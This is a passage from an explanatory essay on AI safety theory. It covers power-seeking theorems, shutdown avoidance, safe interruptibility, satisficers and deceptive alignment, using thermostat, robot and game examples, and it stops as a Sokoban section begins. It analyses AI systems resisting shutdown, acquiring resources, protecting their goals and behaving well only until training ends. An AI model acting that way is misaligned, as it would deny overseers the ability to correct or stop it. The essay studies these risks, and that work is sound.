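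Cifuentes points out that the conclusion can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could be optimal for all such goals without any information about the hidden states. This matters for feedback controllers because a thermostat's goal, for example, refers to the thermometer reading. Even a controller that could bring its readings to any sequence of values might contain only a model of the readings. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one could recover from such an agent.

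### Having a model and searching it

The results differ in which controllers they cover and in what those controllers must contain. The last column applies each result to the room's thermostat with integral action.

| Result | Controllers covered | What they must have | Integral thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Those that see the system's state and make the outcome as predictable as possible, without needless randomness | A fixed response to each state | Not covered, as its response depends on past errors |
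| Wentworth's bottleneck | Optimal ones that must summarize observations before learning their task | Probabilities of the system's states | Not covered, as its task is fixed |
| Internal model principle | Linear ones that cancel a class of disturbances exactly, even if the plant changes slightly | A copy of the process behind the disturbance | Covered, and the copy is its integrator |
| Virgo and colleagues | Every good regulator | Beliefs that an observer can attribute to it | Covered |
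| Touchette and Lloyd | Those that reduce entropy more than any blind policy could | Information about the current state | Covered when it beats that baseline |
| Richens and colleagues | Those competent at many multi-step goals | The world's transition probabilities | Not covered |

A simple controller can therefore do its job very well without a world model, but a general-purpose agent that can carry out almost any long task must have one, at least under the assumptions of the last theorem. This holds whether or not its designers gave it an explicit model. So training for many goals is a better reason to expect a world model than good control is.

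But Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, which the agent need not use for planning. A huge table that listed the right first action for every goal and history would meet their definition of a competent agent. It would encode the world's probabilities, because someone could extract them by querying it with the right sequence of goals, but nothing in the table would predict anything or compare two plans. No real agent could store such a table, so a practical agent needs a more compact way to choose its actions. Whether trained networks do this by searching a model is an empirical question.

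Searching doesn't require a world model either, since an extremum-seeking controller searches without one. The precomputed controller that warms the room before a cold spell uses a model to act in advance, but it doesn't search, because it never compares heating levels.

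## Power-seeking, resource use and resistance to correction

A planner with a world model could work out that more energy, money or time would help it, whatever it is trying to do. The instrumental convergence argument holds that capable AI systems would therefore seek such things by default, and would also resist anyone who tried to switch them off or change their goals. ("Instrumental" here means useful for something else.)

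### The argument and its premises

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed what he called the basic AI drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence*, they include protecting oneself, keeping one's utility function unchanged, improving oneself and acquiring resources. In *The superintelligent will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, because these would help them achieve their final goals.

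The argument has four premises:

1. Some means, such as staying in operation and having resources, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal, including through effects that come much later.
3. Nothing else the system is after outweighs the benefit of these means.
4. The system is able to get them, even if people object.

The first premise concerns goals and the world, so its truth doesn't depend on how the system works. The second seems to require a system that compares futures. Most of the mathematical work addresses these two premises, while philosophers have mainly doubted that the conclusion follows from the first.

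### One outcome on the left, three on the right

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the first premise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A simple example illustrates their results. An agent at a fork can go left to a state where it will stay permanently, or right into a hallway where it can choose among three other final states. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and the rewards of the four final states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

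The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these arrangements and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues' theorem generalizes this counting to environments with chance events and more complicated long-run behaviour. It applies when the two sides lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. In that case, at least half of the arrangements that favour one side over the other favour the side with the larger set.

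"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state by acting optimally, taken over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left side of the fork, which offers one reward, has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hallway offers a choice of three rewards and has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

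Shutdown is like the left side of the fork, because an agent that is switched off stays in one state, while a running agent can usually reach many others. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward therefore avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the nearest ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The result depends on the agent looking more than one step ahead. If the agent at the fork cared only about the reward at the next step, it would compare the state on the left with the hallway and ignore the three rooms beyond the hallway, so each option would be better half the time.

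The definition of power also doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a junction that leads to three final states and one that leads to two of them. The first has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the first would be a detour.

The more serious limitation is that we can't determine which reward function an agent will have by counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but suspect that rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't see the full state of the world.

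### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It covers any procedure that takes a setting as input and produces an outcome. The setting could be a utility function or a number on a dial.

Suppose that Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0. A maximizer would choose death. If death swaps utilities with the cherry, the maximizer chooses the cherry, and if death swaps with the apple, it chooses the apple. So for every setting of the utilities that leads to death, there are two different settings that lead to survival. In general, a procedure is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if each setting that favours the first set can be rearranged into n settings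 that favour the second, with no two of them the same. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is n-retargetable, then among the rearrangements of a setting that favour either set, at least a fraction n/(n + 1) favour the second.

The proof requires neither a maximizer nor a comparison of outcomes. One example in the paper is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

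Whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to final outcomes matters as much as how many settings there are. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless they first climb down a ladder. For most settings, a procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four, and the player will die. A procedure that picks the final outcome with the highest reward will usually climb down, because nearly all the outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

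"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" describes retargetability as a property of the process that trains a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. A weak training algorithm that never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge can't be retargeted to outcomes in other rooms, whatever the reward. The paper predicts that better algorithms will be more retargetable, so most reward settings would produce policies that seek power once the algorithms are good enough. For learned controllers, the second premise of the argument then applies to the training rather than to the controller. The trained policy need not compare futures if training has already favoured policies that lead to certain futures.

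In a 2022 essay, cited in a footnote to his paper with Tadepalli, Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a network that tries to maximize its reward. Reward changes the network during training, and what the network does in unfamiliar situations depends on how those changes generalize. A theorem about which policies are optimal for most reward functions therefore can't by itself predict what a trained network will do.

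### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the theorems with training. They assume that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training, meaning a goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. For the CoinRun agents, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were consistent. The agent then faces a new situation, where one of its possible actions shuts it down.

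Training never visited the new states, so a goal that is consistent with training remains consistent however the rewards for those states are rearranged. Suppose shutdown is optimal for one such goal. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly, so after the swap it does better by staying on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the consistent goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is at least 90 percent.

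A state counts only if the agent discounts future rewards slowly enough. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, each reward must be worth at least about 82 percent as much as the same reward one step earlier. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the consistent goals, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

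The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a place it has never been. An agent that plans with an accurate model might do that, but a policy without search does whatever its training happens to generalize to. The CoinRun agents, for example, kept running past the places their own critic rated highest. The theorem fits a planner with a randomly chosen goal much better than a policy like theirs.

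### Objections from philosophy

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Bostrom's thesis, that power would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goals, is often used to support the stronger claim that the agent will pursue power. The stronger claim doesn't follow, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an artificial agent would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain more power.

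This objection is weaker against simple controllers. A thermostat controls one quantity and takes nothing else into account, including the electricity bill, unless somebody has built that in. The third premise therefore holds almost trivially for a thermostat, but only because it takes no benefits or drawbacks into account, including the benefits of power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that leave more choices for later. As an example of the first bias, an agent offered a cake, a pie, or a coin toss between the two will never find the toss the best option if it prefers one dessert to the other. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, concludes that we should not think it more likely than not that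 the agent's choices will promote its own survival or get it more resources. A reader of the draft objected that its models contain no actions that put the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which is the purpose of acquiring resources.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is instrumentally convergent but doubts that it predicts much. In many situations, no reasonable measure of power ranks an agent's options, so we can't predict the agent's choice from a general tendency to seek power. At the fork, we can rank the sides by counting outcomes because one side offers three and the other only one, but if both offered three, counting would give no prediction. The convergence claim becomes more useful for prediction if the agent has a chance to obtain absolute or nearly absolute power.

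The claim that an agent will try to preserve itself is also separate from the claim that it will try to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If so, even an ideally rational planner might not resist having its goals changed, although it could still have reasons to gather resources.

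### Turning the thermostat's dial

A thermostat meets Turner and Tadepalli's condition in one respect, because turning its dial retargets it. Suppose a thermostat with integral action controls the heated room, the temperature outside is 0 degrees, and the dial has fifteen settings, from 11 to 25 degrees. Each degree above the outside temperature takes 0.1 of heating to maintain, so the five settings from 11 to 15 need at most half of the heater's maximum of 3, and the ten from 16 to 25 need more than half.

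For every setting in the lower group, the upper group has two, one 5 degrees higher and one 10 degrees higher. The thermostat is therefore 2-retargetable from low to high heating, and the theorem correctly implies that at least two thirds of the settings need more than half of the heater's power. The theorem applies even though the thermostat does not compare possible futures, but its conclusion here is only about how much heat the room needs.

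At all fifteen settings, the thermostat does nothing when somebody tries to unplug it, so changing the setting can't keep it running. In this respect it resembles the procedure that always chooses death, and the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues' original theorem doesn't apply either, because its reward functions can assign any number to any state, including being unplugged in a room at 12 degrees, whereas the dial can express only goals of the form "keep the reading at this temperature".

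A learned controller can be different, because its training may be retargetable even if the controller has no dial. For example, a training program might tune a heating policy in simulation, where the policy can lock the cupboard that contains the heater's plug. On some simulated evenings, a person comes to unplug the heater. If the policy ever tries the lock during training, almost any reward for the room's temperature will favour locking the cupboard, provided the rewarded temperature requires heating. The finished policy might then lock the cupboard whenever someone approaches, without predicting what would happen if it didn't. If the person cut the cable instead, a policy that had learned only to use the lock would have no way to respond, while a planner might find one.

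### Why controllers get more capacity

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, is a separate reason to expect better controllers to have more resources. Suppose a regulator has two possible responses to eight possible disturbances, and that under either response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Any one outcome can then result from at most two disturbances, one for each response. The eight disturbances therefore lead to at least four different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses.

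A heater with only two levels, 1 and 2, shows how this works. The room settles 10 degrees above the outside temperature at the lower level and 20 degrees above it at the higher one. The best available responses to eight kinds of weather could look like this:

| Outside | Heating | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 2 | 20, 22, 24 or 26 |
| 10, 12, 14 or 16 | 1 | 20, 22, 24 or 26 |

The heater would need eight levels to hold the room at 20 degrees in all eight cases. The weather has a variety of three bits, and each doubling of the number of heating levels can remove one bit, so the two-level heater leaves two. The condition about different disturbances is essential. A deep cellar stays at the same temperature in all eight kinds of weather without any heater, because the ground shields it from the differences.

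Under the law, anyone who selects controllers for steadiness has a reason to add capacity. An engineer comparing the two-level heater with an eight-level one will choose the second, and so will a training program if the extra levels are among its options. The thermostat has no such preference because it never compares itself with one that has a better heater, so the pressure toward more resources comes from the selection process outside the controller.

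Empowerment measures this capacity from an agent's point of view. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can convey to its observations a given number of steps later. In a deterministic environment, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The two-level heater can produce two different temperatures at the next step, so its empowerment is one bit, and the eight-level heater's is three bits.

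Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure of power, partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look. In one of their examples, the result keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. They also cite game experiments in which an artificial player became an adversary when it minimized a human player's empowerment and became helpful when it maximized it. But like power, empowerment measures what an agent could do, so a thermostat connected to an eight-level heater has three bits of it even if the weather never changes and the thermostat always uses the same level.

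### Running out of heat

Even the simplest controllers can use a lot of a resource, which is different from seeking power. When it is −15 degrees outside, the heated room would need 3.5 degrees of heating per step to stay at 20, but the heater can supply at most 3, so integral action keeps it at that maximum. Engineers call this actuator saturation.

A saturated controller no longer corrects for disturbances. If a thermostat's heater is already at full power and the outside temperature falls by another 5 degrees, the room falls by 5 degrees too, as it would without a thermostat. The controller also uses all the heat available, so its set point looks like a weaker limit on energy use than it did in mild weather. The set point limits the room's temperature, but the energy needed to reach it depends on the weather, the walls and any open windows.

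Connecting a second heater of the same size to the controller would raise the maximum to 6. The room would then reach 20 degrees, the error would disappear, and the heating would settle at 3.5. So this controller's demand for heat has a limit as long as the heaters can reach the set point. An extremum-seeking controller with an open-ended objective, such as the one that minimized the number of times people pressed a button, could run both heaters at full power.

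A controller can also acquire resources without planning if an engineer gives it a rule for doing so. Suppose a large building has several boilers, and a rule starts the next boiler whenever the heating has been at its maximum for ten steps. On a cold night, the system starts one boiler after another until the building is warm. If a faulty thermometer never reads above 19 degrees and the target is higher, the system starts all of them. But it cannot buy another boiler or take heat from the building next door, because nobody has connected those actions to the temperature error. To find new sources of heat, the system would need planning or further learning.

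### Pushing against the pilot

A controller resists any change that people make to the quantity it controls, as the integral controller did when somebody brought a portable radiator into the room. If the occupants use a device with its own controller, the two controllers can work against each other. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, a heater is set to hold the room at 21 degrees, and an air conditioner is set to hold it at 20. Each has integral action and a maximum output of 3. At any temperature between 20 and 21, both keep increasing their output. The heater reaches its maximum, and the air conditioner settles at 1, which keeps the room at 20.

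The two machines together use four units of heating and cooling to do what a heater alone could do with two. If the air conditioner could remove only half a degree per step, it would reach its limit first, and the heater would hold the room at 21 with an output of 2.6. The machine with more spare capacity determines the room's temperature, although neither has any information about the other.

On April 26, 1994, a contest of this kind caused an Airbus A300 to crash while approaching Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found that the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, who was flying manually, had accidentally triggered a lever that commands a go-around, the climb after an abandoned landing. Engine power increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. One of the pilots then apparently engaged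 the autopilots, still in go-around mode, while the crew was trying to continue the landing.

The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to bring the nose down, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail. The autopilot allowed this override but kept control of the stabilizer, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached, and moved it in the opposite direction to hold the flight path for a go-around. The harder the crew worked to descend, the further the stabilizer moved, until it reached its nose-up limit.

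Somebody then disengaged the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it. A stall-protection function increased the engines' power, which pitched the nose up further. When the captain gave up on the landing and added power again, the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. According to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), seven of the 271 people on board survived.

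The commission found no failure or malfunction that contributed to this accident, whereas both Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a faulty sensor. The autopilot did what its mode required, which conflicted with what the pilots were trying to do. Like the 737 MAX's flight software, it treated the pilots' corrections as a disturbance, as it would a gust that pushed the nose down.

Airbus already had a modification that would have made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. Despite three similar incidents since 1985, Airbus had only recommended the change, and the airline planned to make it when the flight computers next needed repair. The commission thought the modification would have kept the aircraft out of the dangerous condition. It also listed among the causes the crew's limited understanding of the automatic system and the lack of a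 warning that the stabilizer was moving.

The modification made the autopilot treat a push on the wheel as an instruction to stop instead of a disturbance to oppose, without weakening the autopilot or improving its goal. People can easily correct a feedback controller if they can reach it from outside its loop, such as through a disconnect button or a thermostat's dial. If they can intervene only through the quantity it controls, they have to overpower it.

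A controller can protect its own goal if its set point is also under feedback control. Turning an ordinary thermostat's dial meets no resistance, because the thermostat doesn't control the dial's position. But suppose a central computer reads all the dials in an office building and returns them to 20 degrees every hour. If an employee turns a dial to 22, it will be back at 20 within the hour. The combined system resists changes to its set points through feedback alone, and people can correct it only by changing the number in the central computer.

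### Learning to avoid the off switch

The autopilots on Flight 140 worked against the pilots' inputs but didn't resist being disengaged. Ordinary controllers do nothing to prevent shutdown because an upcoming shutdown produces no error for them to respond to, and once they are off they can't respond. The exceptions are systems designed to keep themselves running. A backup power supply, for example, measures the voltage from the wall and switches to its battery when the voltage drops, whether the cause is a storm or a person pulling the plug. Without such a design, a system would have to predict the shutdown or learn from earlier ones to prevent it.

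*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied which reinforcement learners would learn to avoid interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore brings an average reward of only 0.5, less than sorting. The person meant only to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have changed the task and given the robot a reason to stay inside.

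Whether a robot learns this depends on a detail of its learning algorithm. Sarsa and Q-learning are two standard methods that keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, they move the value of the latest action toward a target:

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the action taken next)

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best action available next)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later.

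In another example, the discount factor γ is 0.5. A robot can earn 1 per step by taking a route through a second room, or 0.9 per step by staying in the first. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. But an operator can interrupt the robot in the second room by forcing it to take an action that earns nothing. If the operator does this at least half the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75, so staying is better.

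Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the best action will always come next, so its estimate for the second room stays higher. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, which means it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They also fix Sarsa with a small change. When an operator forces an action, the new version updates its table with an action its own policy might have chosen instead.

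The proofs require that interruptions don't keep the robot from exploring. An operator's command therefore takes effect only with some probability, which rises toward 1 as training continues. Under one of the paper's schedules, this probability could be as high as 93 percent after a million steps. This is awkward for an emergency stop, because the command is least reliable early in training, when the robot is also least competent.

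Another condition is that an interruption must work by changing the robot's actions. If a person picks up the robot and carries it inside, Q-learning would treat this as a result of being outdoors and learn to avoid going there too. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all learning methods can be made safe in this way. They say it is unclear for policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of learning the value of each action.

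Neither Sarsa nor Q-learning has a world model or makes plans, so learning to avoid interruption doesn't require a planner. The robot does make a small comparison at each step to find the action with the highest value in its table. But a rule that lists one action for each room could replace the finished Sarsa table and would still keep the robot away from the operator. The robot has to be interrupted before it can learn to avoid the operator, whereas a planner could avoid even the first interruption by predicting that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal.

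Planning doesn't necessarily make an agent resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also constructed an idealized planning agent that learns to act nearly optimally in any computable world without chance events, and proved that it can be made safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that an agent can, in principle, plan with great foresight and still accept interruption.

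### Goals that have an end

Giving a system a modest goal that it can finish may not prevent it from seeking power. Bostrom's example is a planner that has to make a fixed number of paperclips and never stops checking whether it has made them. Suppose the planner assigns a 99 percent probability to having reached the target, and each recount would find and correct half of the remaining possible mistakes. One recount raises that probability to 99.5 percent, and a second raises it to 99.75 percent. The probability never reaches 100 percent, so unless checking has some downside, another check is always better than stopping. Better instruments, more storage and protection against thieves would also help.

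When an integral thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 20, the error is zero, so it leaves the heating where it is. It doesn't estimate the probability that the reading is wrong or compare the benefits of a second thermometer with those of doing nothing. The worry about endless checking applies only to a system that estimates how likely it is to have succeeded and looks for actions that would improve its chances.

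A feedback loop can run forever if its set point is out of reach. For example, an instrument might repeat a measurement until its estimated error falls to zero, but more measurements only shrink the error and never eliminate it. A thermostat has the same problem on a night too cold for its heater. The instrument would keep measuring until it wore out, but it would not try to acquire more instruments.

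Another proposal is to build a satisficer, an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If the level is 9 and each paperclip counts as 1, a 90 percent chance of ten paperclips is enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer wouldn't be safe if it could change itself. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it serves the goal at least as well as a satisficer does. Becoming one may also be the easiest way for the satisficer to reach its target.

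A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, takes part in a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected result before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would wait for the 10, which would raise her expected result to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the game begins.

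Others replied that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it. She would then act like a maximizer in this game anyway. The definition also matters. An agent that is satisfied with any plan worth 9 paperclips on average would accept a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10 but almost certainly produces nothing. An agent that gets no extra credit for paperclips beyond the ninth would reject it. Armstrong pointed out that the second kind of agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so it may have Bostrom's problem instead.

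Several commenters thought the real problem was that satisficing is vague. If many plans are good enough, the definition doesn't stop the agent from choosing a dangerous one, such as building a separate machine that makes paperclips without limit. Armstrong also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility from falling below the target again once it had reached it. He concluded that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because new information could push its expected utility back below the target and had no benefit to offset that risk.

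Both the satisficer and the endless checker are planners. Sally rewrites herself because she predicts how two versions of herself would play and compares the results. The room's proportional controller could also be improved, since it holds the room at 16 degrees when the dial is set to 20. Adding integral action would bring the room to 20, and a planner that could edit its own program would have a reason to add it. The controller leaves the room at 16 until an engineer, or a training program that compares controllers, replaces it.

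## Deceptive alignment and evidence of search inside trained networks

Sally, the satisficer in the game show, rewrote herself because that served her goal. A planner could also try to stop its trainers from rewriting it, and the simplest way might be to behave as they want until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

One illustration of deceptive alignment uses a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training stops after the second episode. Until then, it corrects the robot if it goes to B, and a corrected robot always goes to A from then on. A robot that goes to B in the first episode therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times.

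The argument has three conditions:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, past the point where training changes its parameters.
2. It has information that training selects it for some objective, and some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of being changed to go away, because training will end or because it can escape.

The robot's choice depends on all three. If it cares only about the current episode, it always goes to B. If each episode matters a fixed fraction as much as the one before, waiting is better only when that fraction is above about 0.68. A robot with no information about training has no reason to visit A. If the robot thinks training may never end, the expected number of visits to B from waiting is three times the probability that training stops on schedule, so waiting is better only when that probability exceeds one third. A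 robot that wrongly believes training will end has the same reason to wait as one that is right.

Hubinger and colleagues consider how a system might meet these conditions. Tasks that require planning across episodes could encourage longer-lasting goals. A network that forecasts technology shares might encounter descriptions of AI training in its data. Training could also teach a system about its objective gradually, because each thing it learns about the objective raises its score, and they thought this might work even in systems with modest abilities. The expectation that training will end is harder to learn by trial and error, because the threat of modification is present throughout training. The system would have to infer that training will end or start out with some belief that the threat might not last.

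### Deception by a fixed rule

The robot could behave this way without search. The rule "go to A in the first two episodes and to B afterwards" produces the same path as the planner's calculation, much as the formula for the heated room produced the same heating as the search program.

Training rewards the deceptive rule exactly as much as the rule "always go to A", because the two differ only after training has stopped. A network could therefore learn the deceptive rule by accident, as the heating controller could end up following the corridor's thermometer, but nothing in training favours it over "always go to A". But a planner whose goal is to reach B, and which meets the three conditions, would work out the deceptive rule by planning.

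The planner would also adapt if it detected that the trainers had added a third training episode, and it would send the robot to A all three times. The fixed rule would send the robot to B in the third episode, and training would correct the rule.

A simple controller meets the conditions only in a weak sense. A thermostat keeps its set point from one evening to the next, but it does nothing tonight to affect tomorrow's temperature. The precomputed controller that preheats the room does act for the future, but only because an engineer included the forecast in the calculation. An engineer could also include an inspector's visits, so that the controller behaved well whenever the inspector was present, but the foresight would still come from the engineer.

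Learning from experience is a less likely way for a network to come to protect its goal from training. The warehouse robot that learned to avoid interruptions was interrupted many times, and its reward stayed the same throughout. If training replaces a network's goal, the network can't use that experience to protect the old goal, because it no longer has that goal.

### Learning within an episode

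In *Selection vs Control*, Demski objected to leaving controllers out of the definition of an optimizer. Demski later considered how dangerous a mesa-controller would be. It seems less worrying at first than a mesa-optimizer that searches, because it doesn't plan strategically using a world model. But Demski was worried by evidence that some networks trained by reinforcement learning keep getting better at a task after their parameters have been frozen.

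The experiments used bandit problems, in which each episode brings a new set of slot machines with unknown odds. The networks tried different machines and then settled on the best one. Since the parameters no longer changed, any learning had to happen in the activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs. Demski suggested that training might produce an inner learning algorithm because the outer one gets feedback too rarely or adjusts too slowly. Hubinger added that the outer algorithm can't update the network on the result of an action until the network has taken it, so any adaptation needed before then has to happen inside the network.

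Demski feared that the inner algorithm might build a model of the world even if the outer algorithm didn't. This would bring a controller closer to modelling its trainers and manipulating them, a danger that had seemed limited to systems that search.

Rohin Shah was not surprised by the experiments. A network that plays the video game Pong moves its paddle based on where the ball is, and a network that plays slot machines chooses among them based on which have paid. In both cases, the policy responds to observations. Shah considered the results almost no evidence that networks contain search algorithms.

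Such learning can require only a very simple rule, such as staying with a slot machine after a win and switching after a loss. Suppose one machine pays 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The player doesn't know which is better, so the first pull wins half the time. By the second pull, the player is at the better machine with probability 0.9, and the chance of winning rises to 82 percent, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The rule involves no world model and no comparison of plans. Integral action in a feedback controller also adapts while its gains stay fixed.

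Demski agreed that the boundary is vague. A network that predicts rain more confidently the longer it has been raining has only learned a pattern. If the patterns keep changing, good prediction requires adapting to many kinds of pattern, and eventually the network may contain something like a general learning algorithm. Shah also saw a continuum, and compared the difference to that between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice. Demski took the continuum as a reason to expect such problems to appear gradually as networks improved, having previously thought of them as a rare and sudden event.

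Learning within an episode could help a controller find new ways to pursue a wrong goal without searching. It's less clear how this learning would lead to deceptive alignment. A player can learn about a slot machine by pulling its lever, but a controller can't learn what happens after training by trial and error during training. It would still need a model from which it could infer that.

### Small circuits that copy a searcher

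If search is the danger, one might try to prevent it by limiting a system's computation. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy later constructed counterexamples to related claims about small circuits and deception.

Kosoy's circuit reproduces the behaviour of another agent. Demski took it to show that a minimal circuit might avoid search by doing something closer to memorizing a searcher's answers, and that this would be just as concerning. Kosoy replied that a circuit that simulates a searching agent is itself searching. The number of gates a circuit needs to reproduce a program is not much larger than the number of steps the program runs for. With a 30-bit input, a table of all the answers needs about a billion entries, so simulating a million-step search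 takes a much smaller circuit. Demski concluded that memorizing becomes competitive only when the search time grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The two disagreed about what to call the circuit, but the risk is the same under either description. A circuit that copies a deceptive planner's outputs will behave deceptively wherever the copy is accurate. Developers could accidentally create such a copy by training a network to imitate a planner whose goal they had misjudged.

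### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect training to produce internal search. One is that search is compact. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up a lot of space, while a short program can find a route through any maze. Training that favours simple solutions may therefore produce the program even when there is only one maze to solve.

The other reason is that search adapts to varied situations, which they express in a small model. Let P be the amount of optimization that training can do, measured in bits, and N the number of different situations, each of which requires its own policy. If the trained network does x bits of optimization itself, and training has to spend f(x) bits to give it that ability, then each situation receives

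(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With ten situations and no internal search, each situation receives 100 bits. The best amount of search is 5 bits, which raises the total for each situation only to 102.5. With 1,000 situations, each receives one bit without search, but 31.6 bits if training uses all 1,000 bits to build the search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why variety matters, since a network can apply the same search to every situation, while training has to divide its direct tuning among them.

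In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objected that the compactness argument ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is a very short program, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output, and search would use some of it. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers.

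Vendrov wrote that the argument is weaker for tasks such as randomized mazes, which offer few shortcuts. It may also not apply to evolution, because a genome has to describe a brain in relatively little space.

John Wentworth answered that Vendrov's notion of search was too narrow. He defined a search process as one that takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a solution. People working on hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and consider few complete solutions. Vendrov called this "not very search-like" and noted that some equation-solving methods compute the answer without trying any candidates, as the formula for the heated room does.

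Much of this disagreement is about the word "search", but deceptive alignment doesn't depend on how many candidates a system examines. It requires a system that can use its goal and its information about training to work out what to do in a new situation, which Wentworth's kind of problem-solver could do. Vendrov's argument is a reason to doubt that networks examine long lists of candidates, but a weaker reason to doubt that they reach the same plan more efficiently.

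### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence about what training produces comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. New levels are also easy to generate, so Sokoban is the kind of task where even Vendrov thought search might develop.

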